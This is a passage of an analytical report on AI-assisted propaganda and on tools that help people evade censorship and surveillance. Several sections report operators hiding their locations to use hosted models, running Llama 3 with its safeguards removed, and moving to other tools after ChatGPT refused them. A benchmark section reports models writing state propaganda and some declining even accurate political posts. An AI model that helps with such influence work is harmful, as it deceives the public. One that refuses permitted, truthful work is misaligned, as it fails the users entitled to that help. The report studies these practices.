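OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so operators in both countries disguised their locations. They accepted the risk that an American company would read their drafts and expose them. Like Musser's cost estimates, this weakens the assumption that governments will have good propaganda models whether or not the public does. Either the operators had nothing as good at home, or they found the American services more convenient. Either way, public access helped them, so *g*, the factor by which release multiplies an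 operator's effect, is probably a little above 1 even for states.

### One site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like a news site in Washington. A Russian operation ran it, using a ready-made publishing template and fictitious journalists, to plant false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The other articles were there to make the site look real. Until September 2023 the operators copied them almost word for word from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site. On September 20 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. Some of the published articles still contained the model's notes on the slant the operators wanted.

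In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch to compare the same site with and without AI. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and looked at volume, breadth and persuasiveness.

After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues avoided overstating the rise by comparing it with the busier period before the slowdown. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing. Easier writing is also not an obvious explanation, since copying and pasting already took almost no effort. AI gave the operators more usable material, because it could rewrite a Fox News report or a Russian article in English with the right tone.

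Wack and colleagues measured breadth with a statistical model that sorts text into 28 topics, calculating how evenly each article was spread across them. This measure, called entropy, is zero for an article on a single topic. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But entropy measures how mixed each article is, not how many subjects the site covers, so a site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the coverage broadened. A separate test found much more coverage of guns and crime after the switch, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

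A survey experiment with 880 Americans tested persuasiveness using ten articles about the Ukraine war from each period. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Reading articles from either period increased agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility did not change.

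If each article had kept the same number of readers, publishing equally persuasive articles at 2.4 times the rate would have had about 2.4 times the effect. This is the most direct estimate available of what an operator gains, but it is doubtful that readership per article stayed the same. Wack and colleagues had no data on readership, and the participants read the articles because they were in a study. The stories that spread widely were the ones the operators had crafted carefully, and AI mainly increased the amount of filler around them. A constant supply of filler makes a site look more like a newspaper, but doubling it would not necessarily make a planted story twice as believable.

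BBC journalists and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. Within months, several sites using the same methods had appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities. AI had made it easy for the operators to replace what they lost through the exposure.

### Operators with their own models

Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, gave the name CopyCop to a network of such sites with ties to DC Weekly. DC Weekly had depended on OpenAI, which could have cut it off. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes at least 200 new fictional news sites and reports that the operators had begun to run their own models, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with its safeguards removed. Musser's cost model predicts this switch, which is the clearest known case of released weights helping a propaganda operator.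 The operator mainly gained protection from being cut off, since it had already been producing articles with a hosted model.

Storm-1516, a Russian network, works in much the same way. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, it usually plants an invented claim on a website posing as a news outlet, then spreads it through anonymous X accounts and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the network produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of them. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from the network in the same quarter, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

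Ukrainian intelligence says that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the network's servers and AI tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making this accusation. If the accusation is true, a state with its own AI researchers chose to fund an outside group's tools for this work. The number of stories and videos doesn't show how many people saw them. Planted stories can also reach people who never visit the fake site, for example when a chatbot repeats them.

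A much smaller group could probably set up a similar operation. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models that run on ordinary hardware, three of them open-weight. Each model replied to 180 Reddit discussions as eight invented characters, from far left to far right. Another model then graded how well the 11,520 replies fitted their characters. The choice of character mattered more than the model. When a model answered a counter-argument, it kept more closely to its character's ideology and produced extreme content more often.

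Olejnik concludes that small actors can automate propaganda, and that defenders should concentrate on spotting campaigns instead of restricting models. The experiment supports part of this, but it measured consistency and not persuasion, no human read the replies, and the grader was a version of one of the four models under test. The consistency could also help defenders, since real people are less predictable, although operators who knew this could vary the replies. Olejnik expected covert operators to avoid other companies' servers for fear of exposure, but by 2026 Iranian state institutions were using AI hosted by Anthropic to write their manuals.

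Operators who do use a company's model can choose one that is more likely to comply. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write posts promoting real claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, leaving out claims that fact-checks had found true. It scored each model by the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim nor made it worse. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did best at 91 percent, and Ministral 14B from the French company Mistral did worst at 9.3 percent. Mistral's small models often added damaging details missing from the original claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the claims 44.5 percent of the time but never made them worse.

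The size of that gap matters more than the average because an operator needs only one model that will comply. Digital Watch reports that when ChatGPT refused some requests from accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, related work continued with other tools. One company's safeguards therefore make its own product safer but do little to reduce the total amount of propaganda unless every comparable model has them.

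Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Some models scored well in the benchmark partly because they declined to write about politics at all, which doesn't help an activist who wants to publicise something true. All but one of the models from Chinese developers were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts based on accurate criticism of China than posts on harmless political claims. DeepSeek's two models promoted more than 60 percent of the state-backed claims. The same free model could therefore give a propagandist much more help than a Chinese dissident.

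### Propaganda for hire

Private companies now sell influence operations. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. The sites took different sides in different countries and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants. Anthropic suspected that customers with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo had paid for some of the work, but could not identify them. Most of the articles drew hardly any response.

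Publishing at high volume also exposed the network. On September 11, 2025, its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of one another. Noticing this required comparing the sites, so a person reading only one of the articles could not have noticed it, however good their AI assistant was.

Anthropic linked the Malaysian election platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, and its users invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. The company presented the product as a tool for countering disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently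 without success. The sellers' own dashboard showed millions of views, but Anthropic found no evidence that the content had reached real communities, so buyers of such services may be deceived as well as the public.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI-generated ads openly and spent $187 million promoting them, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party accounted for about 90 percent of the spending. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, though that figure was very small. Ads with named sponsors are not influence operations in the sense used here. But the money went on distribution, which AI has not made cheap and which most of the covert operators lacked. Free AI tools help a poorer campaign make an ad but don't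 help it pay for airtime.

### The limits of takedown reports

Companies can report only what they catch on their own systems. Anthropic's investigators cannot follow an operation once its content leaves Claude, and Meta cannot see what CopyCop's operators do with a downloaded copy of Llama. The published cases therefore overrepresent people who used hosted models and were careless or conspicuous. In Anthropic's sample, for example, the Iranian users hid their locations but then named their institutions in conversation. These cases cannot show how many operators prefer open models, which is the central question in the dispute over open weights.

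Even for hosted models, each company sees only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that an operation Anthropic had exposed was run by an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. Some cases also start with tips from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Wagner mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic.

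The companies are also writing about their own products, so they have reason to publicise that they catch abuse and to play down what it achieved. Since both sell closed models, every takedown also advertises a safeguard that open models lack. Sometimes the company is itself the target. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts, probably from China, behind a campaign against American data centres and OpenAI. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout, which is a reason to trust the report somewhat more, since a company looking for sympathy could have made the campaign sound more dangerous.

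Ratings can be wrong even when investigators are careful, because operators can deceive them. In October 2024 OpenAI rated a Russian operation called Stop News a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnered with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, which OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 update.

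Takedown reports also leave out defenders, such as journalists who used the same models to trace a network or translate a document, so they cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, even from a single company's product. Researchers have had to ask defenders directly, in surveys and interviews.

Most importantly, the reports rarely measure whether influence operations changed people's beliefs. The Breakout Scale tracks where content spread, and views and shares indicate how many people may have seen it. None of the takedown cases included a survey of people before and after exposure, or of similar people who were not exposed. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. If that effect is small, public access to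 AI could prevent only a small amount of harm.

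## Field experiments on tools for getting around censorship

Takedown reports cover what operators do with AI. The best evidence on what ordinary people do with a tool of their own predates chatbots and concerns circumvention tools, mostly virtual private networks (VPNs), which reach blocked websites through a server abroad. Researchers have given these tools to randomly chosen people and recorded how they used them.

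### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang ran the main experiment, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one of them top-ranked and known as liberal. They set aside 331 students who already used a circumvention tool and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups.

Two groups received a free 18-month subscription to a premium VPN worth $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself. One of those groups, and one of the two without the VPN, also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they got newsletters about blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from the domestic press. Over the next two months, they got four short quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find each answer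 within a couple of minutes on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

| Free VPN | Encouragement | Students | Activated the VPN | Minutes a week on the New York Times after the quizzes ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 185 | – | – |
| No | Yes | 328 | – | – |
| Yes | No | 313 | 55% | about 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 650 | about 69% | about 3.4 |

Nearly half of the students who received only the VPN never switched it on, despite repeated reminders. By contrast, 86 percent of the students who won a subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, activated it within a week, so students weren't ignoring free offers in general. More than a quarter of those who did switch on the VPN made little use of it. The rest spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, over half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 percent of them read foreign news regularly.

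Multiplying those shares (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05) gives at most about 2 percent of the students who were offered the tool. In the formula 1 − *rue*, *r* was 1 because everyone had access, but *u* was 0.02 or less. Even if foreign news had cancelled the whole effect of state propaganda on each student who read it, 98 percent of the total effect would have remained.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains this. They had told the students that the VPN service logged their browsing, and 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women still used it to look at pornography at least once. But students may worry more about being caught reading about politics, which can be dangerous, than about being embarrassed over pornography. Better evidence against fear is that $2.50 was enough to get students to read the New York Times. A more serious problem is that the logs did not show what students read on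 encrypted sites such as Twitter, so some of them may have come across political news there. If they did, it had little visible effect, since students without encouragement spent no more time on foreign sites in weeks with more censored news.

### What the quizzes changed

The newsletters alone had no visible effect on reading. The quizzes raised reading of the New York Times to 5.6 minutes a week among students with an active VPN. The payments stopped in March 2016, but the students kept reading until the experiment ended more than a year later. The 3.4-minute average in the table counts students who never activated the VPN as zero. That is very little, although paying American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's website. Students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading time was 157 percent above average in the week the Panama Papers, a leak about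 offshore companies, became public.

Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of foreign news and so had never read enough of it to find out otherwise. The quizzes got them to read it, after which they trusted foreign outlets more and would pay more for access. Habit could also explain some of the persistence, and the experiment could not fully separate its effect from that of the change in beliefs. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." The newsletters had done that and failed, because the students had to look for themselves.

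By the end, the encouraged students with a VPN could correctly answer nearly one more question out of seven about recent events that Chinese media had not covered. They rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on an 11-point scale, a drop of about a fifth. The share planning on graduate school abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21 percent among other students, but they were no more likely to say they had joined protests. Students who received newsletters and quizzes but no VPN hardly differed from those who received nothing, so reading the uncensored news seems to have caused these changes.

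Reading foreign news did not make the students more accurate about everything. They forecast that a Chinese stock index would end 2017 at 3,046 points, but it closed at 3,307. They also became too optimistic about American growth. The results are strongest on knowledge of censored events, where there is a right answer. They are harder to judge on political attitudes, where Chen and Yang decline to treat a change as a move towards the truth.

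Some of this knowledge spread. If a student browsed foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, each roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Rooms held four students, so one informed student informed about 0.4 others (3 × 0.127). News spreads through a population by itself only if each person who hears it tells more than one other, and 0.4 is well below that. Friends outside the room may have heard too, but the data could not show this. Students without a VPN had no way of knowing there was something to ask about, and those with one tended to assume everybody else already knew.

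Chen and Yang then simulated what would happen if every student had the tool. Free access alone would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by 3 percentage points. Access with encouragement would add another 30 points and bring the total to 98 percent. That estimate is probably too high for most news, since news of the Panama Papers spread between roommates more readily than news of other events. It also assumes that the government would not respond if students across a campus read the New York Times. The students came from elite universities, and about a quarter dropped out before the last survey, at similar rates in every group.

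### The Instagram block

Governments sometimes create demand for these tools by suddenly blocking a popular site. China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) used location-tagged posts to count how many people in mainland China kept using it. The average number of daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it. The 53 percent who stayed must have been using a VPN or a similar tool, because Instagram no longer worked without one.

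Many of the people who got around the block had only just installed a VPN. VPN Express, an iPhone app, went from 1,229th in the Chinese download rankings to 6th overnight. Hobbs and Roberts estimate very roughly that 8 to 16 million people got around the block. As the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship software, points out, the new users could have installed a VPN earlier, but they did so only when they lost something they used every day.

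When China blocked Instagram, people who used a VPN to get back to it could also reach everything else the government had blocked. The rate of new Twitter sign-ups in China jumped by more than 600 percent on the day of the block, with no similar rise in Hong Kong, where the block did not apply. Almost 80 percent of the accounts that the new users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but within a day or so the new users mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and on China's leaders. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who wanted their old photos and friends back also gained access to political information.

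The effect was real but small. Blocked Wikipedia pages drew about 160,000 extra views on the day Instagram was blocked. If 8 million people got around the censors, that is one extra view for every fifty of them, and some of the views may have come from outside China. Nearly half of Instagram's users in China lost access to the site. The government mainly wanted to keep pictures of the protests out of the mainland, so it may have considered the block worthwhile despite the extra Wikipedia views.

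Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect only when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they run little risk of punishment. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, which gave users time to leave gradually. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that sudden blocks in Turkey, Iran and Egypt may also have pushed people towards VPNs, but the effect should be weaker wherever using one carries a penalty. In China, VPN services began to report disruption within about two months of the Instagram block. The timing is consistent with the government trying to stop the VPN use its block had encouraged, though Hobbs and Roberts cannot show that this was the reason.

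### West German television

People who gain access to foreign media may also become more content with their own government. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) studied East Germans who could watch West German television. People who disliked the regime were presumably keener to watch, so the study used regional differences in reception for a fairer comparison than viewers against non-viewers. Most of East Germany could receive the broadcasts, but the district around Dresden mostly could not, because it was far from the transmitters and cut off by the terrain. In a survey of 3,564 mainly young East Germans in 1988 and 1989, 64 percent of those in Dresden never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere.

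Exposure to West German television raised support for the East German regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, an increase that Kern and Hainmueller put at 11 to 15 percent. They argue that East Germans mostly watched it for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. Viewers were considerably more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Dresden's residents also applied for exit visas at more than twice the average rate of the surveyed districts, although applicants could lose their jobs.

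The comparison depends on Dresden being otherwise much like the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller checked housing, jobs, pollution and votes in the 1946 elections, and did not find that Dresden stood out. They found the same pattern in a 1984 survey and in Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception. In a later article, summarised on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011), Kern found no support for the common belief that West German television helped to spread the protests of 1989.

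In Beijing, by contrast, the students who read foreign news became more eager to leave the country. This difference is most likely due to what people chose to read or watch. Chen and Yang paid students to read about polluted groundwater and labour unrest, while East Germans had no such incentive to watch the news.

### Russia since 2017

Russia's recent blocks resemble China's Instagram block, but affect far more people. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) describes how the restrictions grew. A 2017 law required VPN providers to block their Russian users from banned sites. A 2019 law made telecoms operators install equipment that lets the state internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter traffic directly. In August 2025 the government began to restrict WhatsApp and Telegram, messaging apps many Russians used every day. OSW's *Russia blocks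 Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that Telegram lost few users in the first three months of 2026, but the authorities blocked it almost completely in April.

People in Russia responded much as the Chinese Instagram users had. According to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026), the five most popular VPN apps had 9.2 million downloads from Google's app store in March, 14 times as many as a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of new users, because Roskomnadzor keeps blocking VPN services and people must keep finding new ones. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, cites an independent analyst's estimate, based on internet searches, of up to 66 million VPN users in April, more than 45 percent of the population. Surveys by Russia's independent pollsters suggest slightly lower figures.

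VPN use in Russia is closer to the Instagram result than to a refutation of the Beijing one. The Straits Times describes Russians who turn on a VPN to chat with friends abroad. Officials loyal to the government use VPNs too, and President Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev posts regularly on X, which people in Russia cannot open without one.

VPN use was also below average among the people most exposed to state television. In a March 2025 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, 78 percent of people who watched television news several times a day did not use any service for getting around blocks, nor did 84 percent of older respondents. Those shares have probably fallen, since the survey came a year before the surge, but these tools can do little against propaganda if its most faithful viewers don't have them.

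Blocks also work better with time. The share of Russians who visited YouTube fell from 38 percent in early 2024 to 21 percent in August 2025, after the state slowed the site down, according to Levada data reported by the analysis project Re: Russia (2025). In the early weeks of the Telegram block, 49 percent of Russians still read its channels, according to Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026). By July, only about a tenth used Telegram channels to follow the news, half as many as before the block, according to the Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so these figures can't be compared directly. Another tenth used channels on MAX, the messenger that the state promotes as a replacement, and more than half still got their news from television.

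Re: Russia is less pessimistic about the longer run, reporting that user numbers drop sharply after each block and then level off or even recover. None of these sources measures whether Russians with a VPN believe different things about the war in Ukraine or about their government.

### How states raise the cost

China and Russia have mostly made VPNs a nuisance to use rather than punishing people simply for using them. Roberts told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that internet users are so impatient that making some information slightly harder to reach can greatly change what they read. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before China blocked Instagram, people in Hong Kong were about 65 times as likely as mainland internet users to post on Twitter on a given day, even though VPNs were legal on the mainland and not very hard to get.

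Russia has applied the same approach to daily life. Since April 2026, banks, government offices and large online shops have blocked online visitors who have a VPN switched on. According to The Moscow Times, the government told platforms that if they didn't do this, they could lose their place on the "white list" of sites that keep working when it shuts down mobile internet. A person in Moscow may have to turn off a VPN to buy a train ticket and turn it back on to read a message from abroad.

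Russian law on VPN use is vague. The Kremlin said in April that the law does not punish it, according to The Moscow Times (2026), but using a VPN counts as an aggravating factor in criminal cases. Courts have acted more directly against companies, and Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) found that magistrates in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun to convict internet providers whose traffic bypassed the state's filters.

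These measures have also caused problems for the state. A mobile outage of nearly three weeks in Moscow in March annoyed officials as well as voters. Putin's approval rating in a state poll fell from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April, although rising prices, taxes and tiredness with the war probably contributed. Also in April, Putin told the government to go more gently and told lawmakers that relying only on bans was "counterproductive". But after the parliamentary elections in September, ten VPN services reported tighter blocking within one week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). The budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering, and a ministry wants to charge VPN users much more for mobile internet.

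Chen and Yang argue that where few people want uncensored news, a government can tolerate gaps in its censorship, which spares businesses that depend on foreign websites. A government no longer has that option once a large part of the population has a VPN, as in Russia. Re: Russia expects a permanent white list next, which would block everything online that the state has not approved.

### From VPNs to AI models

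The Beijing result is a reason not to count every chatbot user as a defender against influence operations. Students who use a chatbot for coursework may check political claims with it as rarely as the Beijing students opened foreign news. Only surveys can show how many do check. The quizzes also suggest that getting people to check claims with AI a few times would achieve more than telling them to, since the newsletters failed and practice costing a few dollars had effects that lasted more than a year. That is a guess based on one experiment with elite students and a newspaper.

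States can make AI harder to use, much as they do with VPNs. OpenAI does not serve Russia, so Russians need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and anything that makes VPNs slower or riskier does the same to ChatGPT. If the state allowed only sites on a white list, ChatGPT would not work at all, but an open-weight model on a laptop still would. That is a much stronger reason to want control of AI, as well as access to it, than any in the letters and speeches on open weights. However, a model that runs offline has no information about events after its training. It could explain the history of a war but not what happened at the front yesterday.

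VPNs also differ from chatbots in other ways. A VPN gives access to dozens of news organisations that disagree with one another, whereas a chatbot gives one answer, which its maker can slant. But using a chatbot takes less effort than reading a foreign newspaper, and effort mattered a great deal in China and Russia. A VPN also does little for an operator except disguise their location, while a language model writes the operator's articles. Experiments with VPNs can therefore inform estimates of *u*, and to some extent of *e*, but they contain almost no information about *g*.

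These experiments also concern a state that withholds information. Someone in a country with a free press who faces a thousand fake accounts can already read the New York Times and needs help recognising the accounts or checking their claims. For that person, the Beijing experiment is relevant mainly as evidence that people seldom seek out corrections available to them.

Today's chatbot users may most resemble Chinese Instagram users in 2014, who installed a censorship-circumvention tool for non-political reasons and then sometimes used it to read about Tiananmen Square. This is the more hopeful comparison, because chatbot users already have chatbots on their phones. It also suggests that a censor would try to replace foreign chatbots with domestic ones. Hobbs and Roberts found no clear Chinese substitute for Instagram, and expected people to give up a blocked service more easily where a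 domestic one could replace it. China already has capable chatbots, though most of those that Quelle and colleagues tested were reluctant to criticise China. A student with a good domestic assistant would have little reason to look for a foreign one.

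## The record of counter-surveillance tools

Surveillance can weaken public resistance to an influence operation. People who think someone is watching are less likely to open a blocked site, and a journalist with spyware on their phone cannot protect the sources who might expose a propaganda outfit. Citizens have used tools to hide from surveillance, detect it, or monitor those conducting it, and some of these tools use AI.

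The evidence on these tools is weaker than that on VPNs. It has no equivalent of the Beijing experiment and consists mostly of comparisons between countries and accounts of single cases. Country comparisons can show that people use a tool more under repression, but not whether it kept anyone out of prison. Single cases usually become known because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often a tool works.

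### Tor and repression

Tor is free software that passes a user's web traffic through at least three volunteers' computers, which makes it hard to tell who is visiting which site. The addresses of most of these computers, called relays, are public, so governments can block them. Tor also has unlisted entry points, called bridges, for people in countries that block the public relays.

*Tor, what is it good for* (Jardine, 2016) compared Tor use in 157 countries from 2011 to 2013 with Freedom House's ratings of their political rights and civil liberties. Tor use was highest in the freest and the most repressive countries and lowest in between, even after controlling for factors such as wealth and internet access. Jardine's explanation is that people in free countries can use Tor without risk, while people in the most repressive ones need it most.

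However, relay use recovers only partly at the repressive end. Jardine estimates that it falls by about 23,700 per 100,000 internet users a year as the repression score goes from 2 to 10, then rises by only about 6,100 between 10 and 14. Bridge use is better evidence that people are evading a censor, and it is highest in the most repressive countries, but the numbers are tiny. Jardine's model predicts that moving China from the middle of the scale to the repressive end would add 1.3 million bridge users a year. That total counts the same person again each day, so it amounts to about 3,600 people a day out of 620 million internet users.

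Country totals also do not show why people use Tor. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* estimates that about 6.7 percent of users worldwide probably use it for malicious purposes on an average day, with 7.8 percent in free countries and 4.8 percent in unfree ones. Chen, Jardine and colleagues (2022), in *Seeking Anonymity on the Internet*, found that knowing about Tor leads only indirectly to using it, through learning how it works.

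Strauch and Weidmann (2022), in *Protest and digital adaptation*, tracked daily Tor use in authoritarian countries from 2011 to 2018. It rose by 1.3 percent after days with several anti-government protests, but did not clearly change after days with only one. The rise disappeared when they moved the protests to random dates in the same year, and there was no similar rise after pro-government rallies or natural disasters. This makes it fairly likely that the protests caused the rise. In Russia, where Tor had nearly 400,000 users on some days, 1.3 percent would be about 5,000 people. Strauch and Weidmann think the pattern fits a small number of careful activists adopting Tor while most citizens remain exposed. Tor could still matter a great deal if those few include the people who inform everyone else.

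### Spyware and the people who find it

Companies such as NSO Group and Paragon sell governments spyware that can read a phone's encrypted messages and switch on its microphone. Some of it infects a phone without the owner clicking on anything or seeing any sign of it. Detection therefore depends heavily on a few expert centres, mainly Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and Amnesty International's Security Lab.

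The experts in turn depend on technology companies' warnings to know which phones to examine. On April 29, 2025, Apple warned a small group of iPhone users that someone had targeted them with advanced spyware. Two of them were journalists who let Citizen Lab examine their phones. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) gave the first forensic confirmation that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had infected iPhones. WhatsApp had warned a third journalist in January, but Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection on his Android phone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms* (2025). The attack may have failed or left no trace. That June, an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the government had used Graphite against two other people, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Italy cut ties with Paragon.

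Exposure has achieved less in Serbia. In December 2024, Amnesty reported that some samples of NoviSpy, spyware for Android phones, sent data to addresses linked to Serbia's security agency. On August 13, 2026, Apple sent a new round of warnings to users in 110 countries, according to The Cyber Express. At least 14 people in Serbia's student movement and civil society and an opposition member of parliament had recently received such warnings. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed that one student's iPhone had NSO's Pegasus spyware on it around the start of 2026. Amnesty and the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian group, also found a new version of NoviSpy on another activist's phone. The head of Amnesty's Security Lab said the evidence suggested that the authorities were infecting phones while their owners were in detention.

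Apple's warnings avoid the low uptake that Chen and Yang found with VPNs, because they reach people who never thought to check. Apple has also fixed the flaw that the Pegasus attack on the student probably used, which protects everyone who updates their iPhone from attacks that rely on it. But users have no say in whether Apple looks for spyware or whom it warns. Citizen Lab advises anyone who gets a warning to assume their phone is infected and seek expert help. The published cases cover only people who received a warning or otherwise reached the experts, so they do not show how many infections go undetected.

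### Identifying masked police in Belarus

In 2020, Alexander Lukashenko's claim to have won the Belarusian presidential election by a landslide set off mass protests, and masked officers beat many of the protesters. That September, Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian game developer in California, posted a video of a program that appeared to recognise eight officers behind their masks. It drew more than a million views. When Meduza investigated (*‘You have no masks’*, 2020), Maximov admitted that the program was not ready. Seven of the eight names had already appeared on a Telegram channel that exposed officers. One of the seven was wrong, and the man it named no longer worked for the Interior Ministry.

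The video may have worked anyway. *For He Will Kill You with His Horrible Sight*, a Society for Cultural Anthropology essay on the unmasking campaigns, describes panic among the security forces and a series of departures. But a leak that needed no AI had exposed many more officers a few days earlier. On September 19, the opposition channel Nexta published details of more than a thousand officers from an Interior Ministry staff database that hackers had copied. The founder of BySol, a fund that supported officers who left, said that 200 people on the list were ready to quit the next day. He had reason to present the campaign as a success, and some of the 200 may not have quit.

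Other activists tried to build working systems. The table's 2020 American example comes from *Face Recognition Face-Off*, and the Society for Cultural Anthropology describes the two later Belarusian examples.

| Project | Claimed method | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| A coder in Portland, Oregon (2020) | A model trained on news, social media and a public database of police photos | By his account, it recognised about 20 percent of the city's police; he kept it private |
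| BYPOL, an association of Belarusian security officers (2022) | Recognising riot police in masks | BYPOL gave no details, and critics soon debunked the claim |
| Cyber-Partisans, Belarusian hackers (2023) | Comparing users' photos with crowdsourced pictures, and treating a similarity score of 99 percent or more as reliable | The service closed within months without explanation |

Masked faces can be recognised. A manager at a Russian facial-recognition company told Meduza that leading systems could find a masked person in a database of a million about 90 percent of the time, if the eyes and a little of the nose were visible. Even at that rate, a search for a thousand officers would miss or misidentify about a hundred. Mistakes were dangerous because landlords evicted officers whom activists had named, and the officers' relatives struggled to find work. Officers who resigned faced state persecution.

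The Belarusian authorities adapted quickly, and Lukashenko stayed in power. State media blurred officers' faces, and courts let police witnesses testify under aliases by video, sometimes in balaclavas and with altered voices. The authorities also used similar technology against the protesters. According to *Operational methods and surveillance*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, they used facial recognition on video footage to identify people who had taken part in the 2020 protests. Human rights groups say they also built fake chatbots imitating those of the opposition to collect users' details and arrest them.

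### Identifying masked agents in the United States

A similar campaign began in the United States in 2025, when agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wore masks during arrests. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, said he and other volunteers had identified at least 20 of them. He claimed AI could reveal a face if at least 35 percent of it was visible. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* rejects this claim and also argues against trusting the police with such a tool. When a model fills in the hidden part of a face, it produces a plausible face that may resemble a stranger's.

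Skinner's work fed into the ICE List, which published the names of more than 100 ICE employees, according to Politico. ICE did not comment on whether his identifications were accurate, so the figure of 20 counts only claimed identifications. Although Senator Gary Peters co-sponsored a bill to make ICE agents identify themselves, an aide said he had serious concerns about the reliability and privacy of such tools.

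ICE's facial recognition makes mistakes too. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the agency's app gave two different wrong names for one detained woman. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. The agency's mistakes may lead to someone's deportation, a more serious harm than the harassment a stranger may face when an activist misidentifies them.

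### ICEBlock and the app store

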